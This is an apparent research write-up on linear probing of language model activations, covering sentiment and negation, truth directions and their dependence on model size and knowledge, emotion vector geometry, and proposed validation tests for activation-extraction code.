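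Small models can probably pass a sentiment test. Tigges and colleagues wrote 27 texts like "Don't doubt it" and tracked the negated word's sentiment score through GPT-2 small. Between the first and tenth layers, the score changed sign in 89% of the texts using the difference of means and in all of them using logistic regression.

The layer where this happens is less certain. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, swapped activations between texts and found that layers 0 to 3 detect the polarity of words, while layers 8 to 11 handle negation and sarcasm. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) instead found that early attention layers move "not" to the phrase it negates and that later layers contribute little. The two results may be compatible, because a word could be marked as negated well before the negation changes the sentiment. A test should require the score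 to reverse at some layer, without specifying which.

In the stories about Carl and Jack, swapping the two attitudes changes the right answer but not the set of words, so the average at layer 0 is the same for both versions. However, Pythia 2.8B was the smallest model that Tigges and colleagues found able to do the task. A newer model of 1 billion parameters may manage it, but a failure would be weak evidence of a bug in the code.

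*Negative Before Positive* (2026) pairs each good-news prompt with a negative one on the same topic, so that recognising the topic is not enough to pass. It counts a success when the good-news prompt scores above zero and the negative one scores below zero, and it expects a model that recognises only the topic to succeed about 50% of the time. But if each score were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the success rate would be 25%, and it would be lower if the two scores tended to rise and fall together. It is simpler to count how often the good-news prompt scores higher than the negative one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

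**Emotion without emotion words.** *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides 192 short scenes that convey an emotion only through events, each with a neutral version of similar length and structure. In one scene, a man finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by four percent.

The scenes still contain telling words such as "died". VADER, a tool that adds up the sentiment scores of individual words, rates the emotional scenes as more negative. Keeman's test statistic corresponds to an AUC of about 0.69, so a probe on these texts needs to score clearly higher.

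In the earlier *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) ran 96 such scenes and 96 neutral ones through six models. In Llama-3.2-1B, a probe separated the two sets with an AUC of 1.000 by layer 4 of 16 in the instruction-tuned version and by layer 6 in the base version. The probe used activations at the colon after "Answer" in a prompt about emotions. It gave low scores to 24 vivid but unemotional scenes, so it was not simply detecting rich description.

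That experiment compared emotional with neutral text, not positive with negative. The larger set also allows the second comparison, with 72 positive scenes (amazement, admiration and ecstasy) and 96 negative ones (rage, terror, grief and loathing). Counting positive and negative words often gives these scenes the wrong sign. The median VADER score is −0.45 for amazement and +0.06 for grief.

The table shows what to expect from a model of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters.

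| Design | Token read | AUC at layer 0 | Should a small model pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out adjectives | Adjective | Near 1 | Yes, measured in GPT-2 small |
| Held-out adjectives | Comma or full stop | 0.5 | Probably, inferred from larger models |
| Balanced negation | Average | About 0.5 | Probably, inferred from 27 texts in GPT-2 small |
| Carl and Jack | Average or last token | 0.5 | Uncertain |
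| Emotional or neutral scenes | Last token of the prompt | 0.5 | Yes, measured in Llama-3.2-1B |
| Positive or negative scenes | Last token of the prompt | 0.5 | Probably, inferred |

### A specification for the test

The test has two parts. The first copies a published setting and checks the overall score. The second uses template sentences to check the position and the order of the layers.

The first part of the test uses real reviews from SST-2, with the same split as Khan and colleagues. The split has 9,600 texts for training, 2,400 for choosing the penalty strength, and the 872 official validation sentences for testing. At every layer, the test averages the activations over the real tokens, leaving out the first if the model has no start token, and trains a logistic regression on the averages. Khan and colleagues used Qwen's chat template, so a run on bare text may score a little differently.

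Part 2 uses templates. It needs 60 positive and 60 negative adjectives that are single tokens and similarly common, and ten templates with a neutral ending, such as "I thought the film was awful, and we talked about it on the way home." The training set puts half of the adjectives in five templates, and the test set puts the other half in the other five, so each set has 300 texts. The code saves the activations at the adjective, the comma and the final full stop at every layer, including layer 0. For GPT-2, all the templates must have the same number of tokens before the comma and in total.

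The next test adds "not" before the test adjectives, reverses their labels, and scores the sentences at the adjective, using the direction from the plain sentences. It leaves out strong adjectives because "not superb" is hardly negative.

| Reading | Layer 0 | Middle layers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, average | Well above 0.5 | About 0.96 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 0.89 in Pythia 410M | Middle layers measured, layer 0 inferred |
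| Adjective | Near 1 | Near 1 | Measured in GPT-2 small, as accuracy |
| Comma | 0.5 | Above 0.9 | Layer 0 follows from the architecture, the rest inferred |
| Full stop | 0.5 | Above 0.75, probably rising later than at the comma | Layer 0 follows from the architecture, the rest inferred |
| Negated adjective | Near 0 | Above 0.5 by the later layers | Reversal measured in GPT-2 small, inferred elsewhere |

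The last layer is a poor place to judge the result. In GPT-2 small, the clusters' accuracy on held-out adjectives fell from 92% to 33% there.

The 300 test texts contain only 30 different adjectives per class, and texts that share an adjective are not independent. It is safer to count each adjective once when calculating how much a guessing classifier's AUC varies, which raises the standard deviation from 0.033 to 0.075. With this larger spread, an AUC of 0.60 at the full stop could easily be chance, while 0.75 is more than three standard deviations above 0.5.

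The real experiment should not go ahead if the value at layer 0 is wrong for the comma or full stop, or if the score on SST-2 is far below the published one. The expected scores at punctuation in later layers, and on negated adjectives, rest on less evidence. If one of those tests fails alone, running the same code on Pythia 2.8B for punctuation, or on GPT-2 small for negation, will help show whether the code or the small model is responsible.

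## Truth and falsehood as a test

A truth direction is a direction in activation space along which true statements score higher than false ones. For example, "The city of Paris is in France" should score higher than "The city of Paris is in Japan". Truth is harder to detect than language or sentiment because no single word marks a sentence as true. The model has to store the relevant fact, and small models store fewer facts than large ones.

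### Truth directions in large models

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) studies LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each of its main datasets uses one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" or "x is larger than y". Other datasets negate these statements or join two of them with "and" or "or". Marks and Tegmark read the activations at the closing punctuation because replacing the activations there changed whether the model labeled a statement true.

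Their probe is the difference of means d, which they call a mass-mean probe. If the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, they add a correction:

score = d · Σ⁻¹h

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the statements vary for reasons other than truth. On other datasets they use the plain score, d · h.

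True and false statements formed visibly separate groups in the 13B and 70B models. In the 7B model, number comparisons grouped by surface features instead, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". The 13B model separated true from false statements in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, while the 70B model separated them in the same direction for both. Marks and Tegmark conclude that linear representations of truth emerge as models get larger. They tested no model below 7 billion parameters.

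Even in the 70B model, a direction computed from one dataset did not always work on another. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a direction computed from "larger than" statements classified 7% of "smaller than" statements correctly in the 13B model and 55% in the 70B model. A classifier that saw only the wording scored 0%, because cues such as a high first number make "x is larger than y" more likely to be true but "x is smaller than y" more likely to be false.

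Training on city statements together with their negations worked much better. The resulting direction correctly classified 96% and 99% of negated translations in the two models, compared with 50% from wording alone.

### Why negation can reverse the score

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain why a direction computed only from affirmative sentences fails on sentences with "not". They studied models of 7 to 27 billion parameters and approximated each activation as a sum of three parts:

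h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

The vector μ is the average for the topic. The label τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does so for affirmative statements but points from true to false for negated ones.

For affirmative statements, the difference between true and false is therefore 2(t_G + t_P). For negated statements, it is 2(t_G − t_P). If we score negated statements along the affirmative direction, the gap between true and false is proportional to

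(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

If t_G and t_P are equally long, the gap between true and false negated statements is zero and the AUC is about 0.5. If t_P is longer, the direction ranks false negated statements above true ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G, which separated true from false statements of both kinds in Llama-3-8B with an AUC of 0.98.

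The balance between the two parts changes with depth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 to layer 10, the probes separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly but scored close to 0 on negated ones. By the middle layers, they worked on both. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues used, each explained about 33%. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-part structure is a stage in the model's processing that does not last into later layers.

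### Vicidomini's fourteen models

The most detailed evidence on small models comes from Vicidomini, whose full-stop experiment appeared earlier. His single axis comes from minimal pairs, like the two affirmative sentences about the Sun, in which one word decides whether the statement is true. It is the first axis that singular value decomposition (SVD) finds for the differences within pairs, which is the unit vector v that maximises

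Σᵢ (v · dᵢ)²

where dᵢ is the true sentence's activation minus the false one's for pair i. Squaring removes the sign, so swapping the "true" and "false" labels within a pair doesn't change the axis. The method needs labels only to decide which end of the axis means "true" and to calculate the score.

The difference of means maximises the sum of v · dᵢ, while SVD maximises the sum of (v · dᵢ)². The two methods usually agree on affirmative pairs but can disagree when a dataset mixes affirmative and negated ones. Averaging mixed pairs cancels t_P but squaring doesn't, so SVD returns whichever component is larger, t_P or t_G. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the SVD axis from mixed pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. The difference of means is therefore the safer choice for mixed data.

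Vicidomini also measured what each model knew. He took 200 prompts from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts, each with a true and a false answer, and let the model continue each prompt with its most likely tokens. He counted a fact as known if the true answer appeared within eight tokens. The share of known facts, called the know-rate, is a lower bound, because a model may know the answer but continue the sentence in another way.

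We can estimate what AUC to expect if the model's knowledge is the only limit. Assume, as with the unmarked sentences in the gender-bias audit, that a probe has to guess only when both statements in a comparison are about unknown facts. For a know-rate k:

AUC = 1 − (1 − k)² / 2

The table compares this estimate with Vicidomini's scores on 250 CounterFact pairs.

| Model | Known facts out of 200 | Single axis | Linear probe | Estimate from know-rate |
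|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 55 | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 63 | 0.790 | 0.848 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76 | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 79 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 72 | 0.690 | 0.831 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85 | 0.785 | 0.903 | 0.83 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 62 | 0.748 | 0.831 | 0.76 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 66 | 0.616 | 0.644 | 0.78 |
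| Gemma-2-2B | 71 | 0.777 | 0.875 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 69 | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.79 |
| Phi-2 | 75 | 0.694 | 0.759 | 0.80 |
| Granite-1B | 52 | 0.662 | 0.806 | 0.73 |
| Granite-3B | 68 | 0.682 | 0.832 | 0.78 |

The scores were much higher on 45 pairs of common facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols. Qwen2.5-1.5B had learned these facts, and its single axis scored 0.938 and its probe 0.989. No run with shuffled labels scored as high as the axis.

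Negation had the effect the formula predicts. In the same model, the direction computed from affirmative facts scored 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. Its cosine similarity with the direction computed from negated facts was −0.415. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, this makes t_P about 1.56 times as long as t_G. Layer 14 of 28 in this small model therefore resembles an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

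### Is the problem size or knowledge?

These results could mean that small models lack a dependable truth direction, because truth is an abstract concept that only larger models represent well. Alternatively, small models may have a truth direction for the facts they know, but score poorly when a test includes unknown facts, mixed categories or negation.

The results for the five Qwen models support the explanation based on knowledge. The models rank in the same order by know-rate, axis score and probe score, although some of the gaps are tiny. The most useful comparison is between Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which is twice as large but has a nearly identical know-rate and almost the same axis and probe scores.

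The know-rate estimates support the same conclusion. The probe scores above the estimate in 12 of the 14 models, as we would expect if the know-rate is a lower bound. The exceptions are Phi-2 and OLMo-2-1B. OLMo's probe scores 0.644 against an estimate of 0.78, a gap far too large to be sampling error. Its know-rate is slightly higher than Qwen2.5-1.5B's, so lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain its score. Vicidomini warns against comparing know-rates across families because tokenizers and completion styles differ, but those differences would have to mask a very large gap in knowledge to explain OLMo's result.

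Vicidomini also looked at 33 categories of fact separately, such as native language or country of origin. In OLMo, the AUC exceeded 0.6 in only 13 of them. He interprets these 13 as the categories the model knows, but that is partly circular because he selected them by the truth score, not the know-rate. Their signal is probably real, though, because with 60 pairs per category, only about one of the 33 would pass by chance. The relationships between the categories' directions were also much more reproducible across samples for these 13 (a correlation of 0.905) than for all 33 (0.586).

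Mixing different kinds of facts lowers the score of a single direction much more than that of a probe. When Vicidomini combined CounterFact with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the single direction's score for Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 0.792 to 0.638, while the probe's score barely changed, from 0.854 to 0.841. The activations still contained the information, but one direction could not capture it well across both datasets.

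A single category can also dominate the overall axis. In an earlier analysis of eight categories, the overall axis had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the axis for continents. The continents axis pointed in the opposite direction to the axes for several language categories. The sentences in that analysis had no final full stop, so the exact figure may not apply to the newer data.

The single axis can also miss truth because other information in the residual stream obscures it. In Llama-3.2-1B, an axis fitted to the output of the attention step alone scored 0.821 at the best layer, compared with 0.690 for an axis fitted to the whole stream. In OLMo the improvement was small, from 0.612 to 0.674.

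Tests of whether a direction generalises give the best support for the explanation based on size. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUC above 0.5 as a success. The probes succeeded on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B and all six for its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

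The choice of layer may explain part of this pattern. Bao and colleagues read Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found that t_G and t_P were about equally strong. The same probes might have succeeded on more topics a few layers later. Truth may also still be readable in affirmative statements when probes fail on negated ones.

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, tested whether truth directions affect a model's answers. The models answered "Yes" or "No" to simple statements, nearly always correctly. The researchers then searched for directions whose removal would make a model answer "No" to true statements. Removing a single direction reversed 98.6% of answers in Qwen2.5-3B and 100% in Gemma-2-2B, so models of this size have at least one such direction for facts they answer correctly.

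The difference between model sizes appeared when the researchers searched for up to five directions at once, all at right angles to each other, and tested random mixtures of them. In models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the mixtures still reversed over 90% of answers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the rate fell to 45.1% with two directions, and in Gemma-2-2B it fell to 53.7% with three.

These directions may represent "answer yes" rather than "this is true", because the search optimized for changes in the answer. They worked best at 60 to 75% of the model's depth, while truth was most readable at 32 to 54% in the four models for which Vicidomini gives this figure.

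Whether a model has a truth direction that works across topics and negation seems to depend on the model's size or capability. A direction for known, affirmative facts of one kind seems to need much less, though OLMo-2-1B shows that even this is not guaranteed at 1 billion parameters.

### How a truth direction emerges in training

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) offers an explanation of why models learn a truth direction. False statements tend to occur together. In a set of annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that recognises one false statement can therefore improve its next predictions by relying less on the facts it has memorised.

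Researchers trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of two facts, in which either both answers were correct or both were random. When 99% of the sequences were true, the model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches, but a linear probe could detect truth only after about 7,500.

The long delay makes sense, because detecting truth brings little reward. In an idealised version of the task, knowing whether a sequence is true improves the prediction of the second answer by

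H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits, where ρ is the share of true sequences. This is 1 bit if half the sequences are true but only about 0.08 bits if 99% are.

The model detects truth by combining the vectors for a subject and its answer. If the subject and answer match, parts of their vectors cancel, so the combined vector is shorter than it would be for a mismatch. Normalisation then rescales the combined vectors to the same length, which turns the difference in length into a difference in direction that a linear probe can detect.

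Larger models may work differently. In Pythia 6.9B, Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation plays this role. They also tracked how often the model completed facts correctly during training, and how well a probe could tell whether the preceding statements were true:

| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.648 |
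| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

Here knowledge and the truth signal grew together, without the long delay seen in the one-layer model. That fits the explanation based on knowledge. But the one-layer model memorised its facts perfectly before it had a readable truth direction, so a high know-rate doesn't guarantee a pass. The same thing may have happened in OLMo-2-1B and Phi-2, although the scores alone aren't enough to confirm it.

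### True or merely likely

A direction that appears to separate true from false statements may instead separate likely from unlikely text. For example, "The city of Paris is in France" is both true and likely. Marks and Tegmark found a correlation between the truth of statements and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them, which was 0.85 for the city statements and 0.95 for the translation statements.

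Negated statements that the model rates as likely are often false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country. The correlation between likelihood and truth was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated translations.

Marks and Tegmark also built a dataset of nonfactual text in which the last token was either the most likely or the 100th most likely continuation. Probes trained on this dataset worked on the ordinary translations but did worse than chance on datasets where truth and likelihood conflict. The truth direction in their larger models therefore reflects more than likelihood.

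The evidence is less clear for small models. The score of 0.079 on negated facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B is what we would expect from a direction that tracks likelihood, or simply the association between "Paris" and "France". But if the model encoded only that, the affirmative and negated directions would be exact opposites, with a cosine similarity of −1 instead of −0.415. Vicidomini's general direction also scored 0.954 on new negated facts.

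That last result doesn't establish a unified concept of truth. The model could have one direction for affirmative facts and a different one for negated facts, and a general direction computed from both would still work, because the sum of two directions of equal length points partly along both unless they are exact opposites. Bürger and colleagues have better evidence of unity in larger models, because their general direction also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", which were not in its training data.

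Researchers have found other things that a truth probe may detect:

- **Coherence.** *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.
- **The model's own judgement.** Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, compared wrong answers that models endorsed with correct answers that they rejected. In models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, directions trained to detect correct answers often ranked the endorsed wrong answers higher.
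- **Something that only correlates with truth.** *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes trained on true and false statements often confidently assign one of these labels to statements that are neither.

These problems matter a lot for a lie detector but much less for a test of extraction code. If either truth or likelihood can be read from the activations at a sentence's final full stop, the code has captured something the model computed.

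### Why a failed test at 1 billion parameters doesn't mean broken code

A poor score on one model does not necessarily mean the extraction code is faulty. The single axis for OLMo-2-1B reaches only 0.616, although Vicidomini's code gives much higher scores on other models. That score is clearly above chance with 250 pairs, but with 45 pairs the standard deviation for guessing rises from 0.026 to 0.061, so 0.616 would be less than two standard deviations above 0.5.

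A correct pipeline can also score near 0.5 for other reasons. The script may read a layer a few blocks past the peak, where the score in Llama-3.2-1B was already close to chance. A direction computed from affirmative sentences can score 0.5 on negated ones if t_G and t_P have the same length. A test that mixes affirmative and negated sentences can fail with SVD but work with the difference of means.

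A score near 0, such as 0.079, is good evidence that the vectors contain information, because code that reads random or constant vectors scores about 0.5. If the direction scores well on affirmative sentences and near 0 on negated ones, the extraction is probably working and the model's t_P is longer than its t_G. If it also scores near 0 on affirmative sentences, the labels are probably reversed.

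### A truth test for small models

A fairer test uses only facts the model knows, from a single category and without negation. Capital cities are a good choice because even small models know many of them.

1. **Measure the know-rate first.** Give the model prompts such as "The capital of France is" and keep the facts it completes correctly. This uses the model's ordinary text output and no hooks, so a bug in the extraction code can't affect it. About 100 known facts are enough. If the model knows fewer than about 50, try another category or a larger model.
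2. **Swap answers between known facts.** France and Italy give two true sentences, with Paris and Rome in the right places, and two false ones, with the cities exchanged. Each country and each city then appears once in each class. All four sentences must stay on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise a probe could learn that "Paris" means "true" and then meet it in a false test sentence, which would push the AUC below 0.5.
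3. **End every sentence with a full stop and read the activation there.** The AUC at layer 0 should then be exactly 0.5, with the same precaution for GPT-2 as in the earlier tests.
4. **Score every layer with both the difference of means and a linear probe.** If only the probe works, the information is present but doesn't lie mainly along one direction. Choose the best layer on the training data, because the highest of many test scores will be too optimistic.
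5. **Use the same prompt format throughout.** Poulis and colleagues found that adding "Is the following correct?" made the truth directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to those from plain statements. They also found that truth was harder to read when a statement required counting or several steps of arithmetic, so a test for small models should avoid both.

With 100 pairs, the standard deviation for guessing is about 0.041, so a score of 0.75 is about six standard deviations above chance. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.938 and 0.989 on common facts, so about 0.9 is probably a realistic target for a similar model. Because this target is inferred from a slightly larger model, a score of 0.75 should still count as a pass for models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters.

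Selecting facts that the model completes correctly makes it harder to distinguish truth from likelihood, because the true answer is then usually also the likeliest one. A pass therefore shows that the code can capture information about the whole sentence, but not that the model represents truth separately from likelihood. To study that, the researcher would need a second dataset of negated facts, with its own check of which ones the model completes correctly.

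If a small model fails this version, the next step is to run the same code and sentences on Qwen2.5-1.5B. If Qwen fails too, the problem is probably in the code or the dataset. If Qwen passes, the small model may not have a readable truth direction, or the code may have a bug specific to that model's architecture. A language or sentiment test on the small model can help distinguish between these two explanations.

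## How readable these concepts are as models shrink

An AUC of 0.89 on sentiment is about right for a model with 0.4 billion parameters, but with an 8-billion-parameter model it would suggest a fault in the extraction code, so the pass mark has to depend on the model's size. The best evidence for setting it comes from studies that apply one method to models of several sizes. Size could affect whether a probe finds the concept, whether one direction is enough to read it, and how deep in the network it is clearest.

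### Probe scores at different sizes

Sentiment has the best data. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. The best probes on the last token of SST-2 sentences were 93.5%, 95.2% and 95.3% accurate, respectively. These are the highest test scores across all layers and twelve types of classifier, so they slightly overstate accuracy. With 1,821 test sentences, the standard error is about half a percentage point, so the 0.1-point gap between the two larger models is not meaningful.

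The models' own answers improved much more with size. When asked for the sentiment without any examples, the three models were right 72.1%, 77.6% and 93.4% of the time. The 1B model's activations therefore contain far more information about sentiment than its answers reflect, so poor answers don't justify lowering the pass mark for a sentiment probe.

Most SST-2 sentences end in a full stop, so the 93.5% result is also evidence that a 1B model's activations at the final punctuation contain sentiment information. The evidence on commas and full stops only suggested this.

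Some studies report accuracy and others AUC. If both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, as in Hai and Li's formula, an accuracy of p at the best threshold corresponds to

AUC = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(p))

The table uses a formula to estimate AUC where a study reports only accuracy. For Khan and colleagues' probe on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the formula converts an accuracy of 89.1% to an AUC of 0.959, which matches the measured value. For the two Pythia models in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, its estimates are 0.010 to 0.015 too high.

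| Model | Accuracy on SST-2 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 78.6% | 0.859 |
| Pythia 410M | 81.8% | 0.885 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruction-tuned | 89.1% | 0.959 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 93.5% | About 0.98 (estimated) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | Not given | 0.969 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 95.2% | About 0.99 (estimated) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 95.3% | About 0.99 (estimated) |

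The largest jump is between Pythia 410M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, which are almost the same size. Pythia trained on about 300 billion tokens and Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion, which probably explains much of the gap, although the two studies also used different methods.

The diffusion language models in *Steering Without Breaking* show a similar range under a single method. Sentiment accuracy peaked at 83 to 85% in two models of 124 million parameters and at about 98% in two models of 7 and 8 billion. The larger models also scored higher at layer 0, with 86 to 89% compared to about 81% for the smaller ones.

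Size matters more for grammar, where no single word reveals the answer. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* covers 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. The experimenters computed a difference of means from one collection of sentences and tested it on 67 sets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from another. It succeeded on 13.4% of the sets in Pythia 14M and 94.0% in Qwen3-14B. In every model except Pythia 14M, it succeeded on at least 27 of the 67 sets.

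The probabilities assigned by all 25 models distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than chance, so a failed probe in a small model doesn't mean the model is insensitive to grammar. The experimenters read only the last layer, which may have made the small models look worse than they are. The sentiment experiments showed that a direction that works well in earlier layers of GPT-2 small can fail in the last one.

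Scores for truth also tend to rise with model size within a family, as Vicidomini's did for Qwen. In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on nine models, including five Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy at the best layer generally increased with size. Probes were nearly perfect on statements about cities but did worse on CounterFact, so accuracy depends on the choice of facts as well as the model.

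The trend also appears with probes trained without labels. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, trained such probes on harmful and safe statements. Across 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters, the larger ones gave higher and more consistent scores.

A test can also be too easy to show any effect of size. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports AUCs above 0.996 after the first 30% of layers in all four Gemma 3 models tested, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The AUC was already above 0.98 within the first fifth of the layers, so the probes may have detected differences in the instructions rather than deception. Language identity is similarly easy to detect at every size.

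### Is one direction enough?

Vicidomini's truth scores on CounterFact show how much a single axis misses compared with a linear probe. The table gives the probe's AUC minus the axis's AUC.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.057 at 0.5B, 0.062 at 1.5B | 0.051 at 3B |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.141 at 1B | 0.118 at 3B |
| Granite | 0.144 at 1B | 0.150 at 3B |

The gap depends much more on model family than on size. Vicidomini writes that it shrinks within each family as the know-rate rises, but the gap grew slightly in Granite, and in Qwen between 0.5B and 1.5B, even though the know-rate rose in both.

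Instruction tuning had a larger effect in Gemma-2 2B, where the gap fell from 0.098 to 0.007 with almost no change in the know-rate. A researcher who uses a single direction should therefore take the pass mark from the same model family and version. On Llama 3.2 1B, switching from a probe to a single axis can lower a truth test's AUC by 0.14.

### How deep the signal peaks

The next table gives the layer with the highest score as a share of the model's depth.

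| Concept and family | About 0.5B | 1B to 1.5B | About 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, Qwen2.5 (Vicidomini) | 54% | 57% | 47% | Unknown |
| Truth, Llama 3.2 (Vicidomini) | No such model | 50% | 36% | No such model |
| Truth, Granite (Vicidomini) | Unknown | 46% | 63% | Unknown |
| Sentiment, Llama 3 (Di Palma and colleagues) | No such model | 50% | 46% | 44% |

The peak moves slightly earlier in the larger Qwen and Llama models but later in Granite. Some of these shifts are too small to interpret, because an off-by-one error in the layer number moves the peak by about 6% of the model's depth in a 16-layer model. It is safer to expect the peak between about one third and two thirds of the way through a model of any size. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that truth probes peaked in the middle layers of every model tested.

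Jin and colleagues conclude that larger models reach their best accuracy at a shallower relative depth. They measure this by a "converging point", defined as the last layer where accuracy is within 3% of the layer before. If the accuracy curve is flat at the end, this definition always picks the final layer. They probably used a different rule to get their published pattern, so it is hard to say how strong the effect is.

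The position of the best layer means little when many layers score about the same. In the deception study, the best layer was layer 8 of 26 in the 1B model and layer 33 of 34 in the 4B model, but the two models' best AUCs differed by only 0.001.

Emotion vectors have a clearer peak. In Jeong's first study, the vectors for 20 emotions were easiest to tell apart near the middle of SmolLM2 1.7B. Their average cosine similarity was 0.960 a quarter of the way through, 0.357 at the middle, 0.407 at three quarters and 0.930 at the end. He found no consistent effect of model size on how distinct the vectors were, since SmolLM2 separated them better than Mistral 7B, and Llama 3.2 3B better than Llama 3.1 8B.

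### How twelve models arrange emotions

Jeong's second study compared twelve models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The script ran the same short passages about 21 emotions through each model and averaged the last-token activations for each emotion. It then subtracted the average over all 21 emotions from each result.

Vectors from different models have different widths, so he could not compare them directly. He calculated the cosine similarity for each of the 210 pairs of emotions within each model, then the rank correlation between two models' lists. A correlation of 1 means that the pairs have the same order of similarity in both models.

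Correlations between the instruction-tuned models, excluding Gemma-3, ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. They averaged 0.825 for pairs in which both models had at most 3 billion parameters and 0.838 for pairs with at least one model of 7 or 8 billion, so including a larger model made almost no difference. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B matched most closely.

These results suggest that the arrangement in a 1.5B model is a good guide to the arrangement in an 8B one. But some of the agreement may come from the passages, because every model processed the same ones, and passages about similar emotions probably share vocabulary.

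Gemma-3 1B was the exception. Its instruction-tuned version had correlations of 0.53 to 0.63 with the other five instruction-tuned models, but its base version had a correlation of only about 0.2, even with its own tuned version. Jeong connects this to anisotropy, the degree to which a model's activations point the same way. He measured it as the average cosine similarity between the activations for 20 unrelated neutral sentences.

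| Model | Width | Anisotropy, base | Anisotropy, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 1,152 | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1,536 | 0.830 | 0.848 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 2,048 | 0.854 | 0.808 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 0.649 | 0.627 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 0.532 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.642 | 0.680 |

Anisotropy had a rank correlation of −0.88 with width and −0.82 with parameter count. But the twelve models are six pairs of base and tuned versions, and nearly every size comes from a different family. Only the two Llama sizes are closely related, and between them anisotropy barely changed in the base versions and rose in the tuned ones. The data can't show whether size itself reduces anisotropy.

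### Why cosine similarity stops working

Suppose the activations for four texts contain a large shared value and two small values that depend on the emotion:

- joy: (100, 4, 1)
- pride: (100, 4, −1)
- fear: (100, −4, 1)
- grief: (100, −4, −1)

The cosine similarity is 0.9998 between joy and pride and 0.9966 between joy and grief. The average over all six pairs is 0.998, about the same as the anisotropy of Gemma-3 1B base. Joy and grief look almost identical because the shared value of 100 dominates the calculation. If the shared value were 4 and the emotional content stayed the same, their cosine similarity would be −0.03.

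Subtracting the mean, (100, 0, 0), leaves only the small values. Joy and pride then have a similarity of 0.88, while joy and grief have −1. In an experiment, the mean should come from the training texts.

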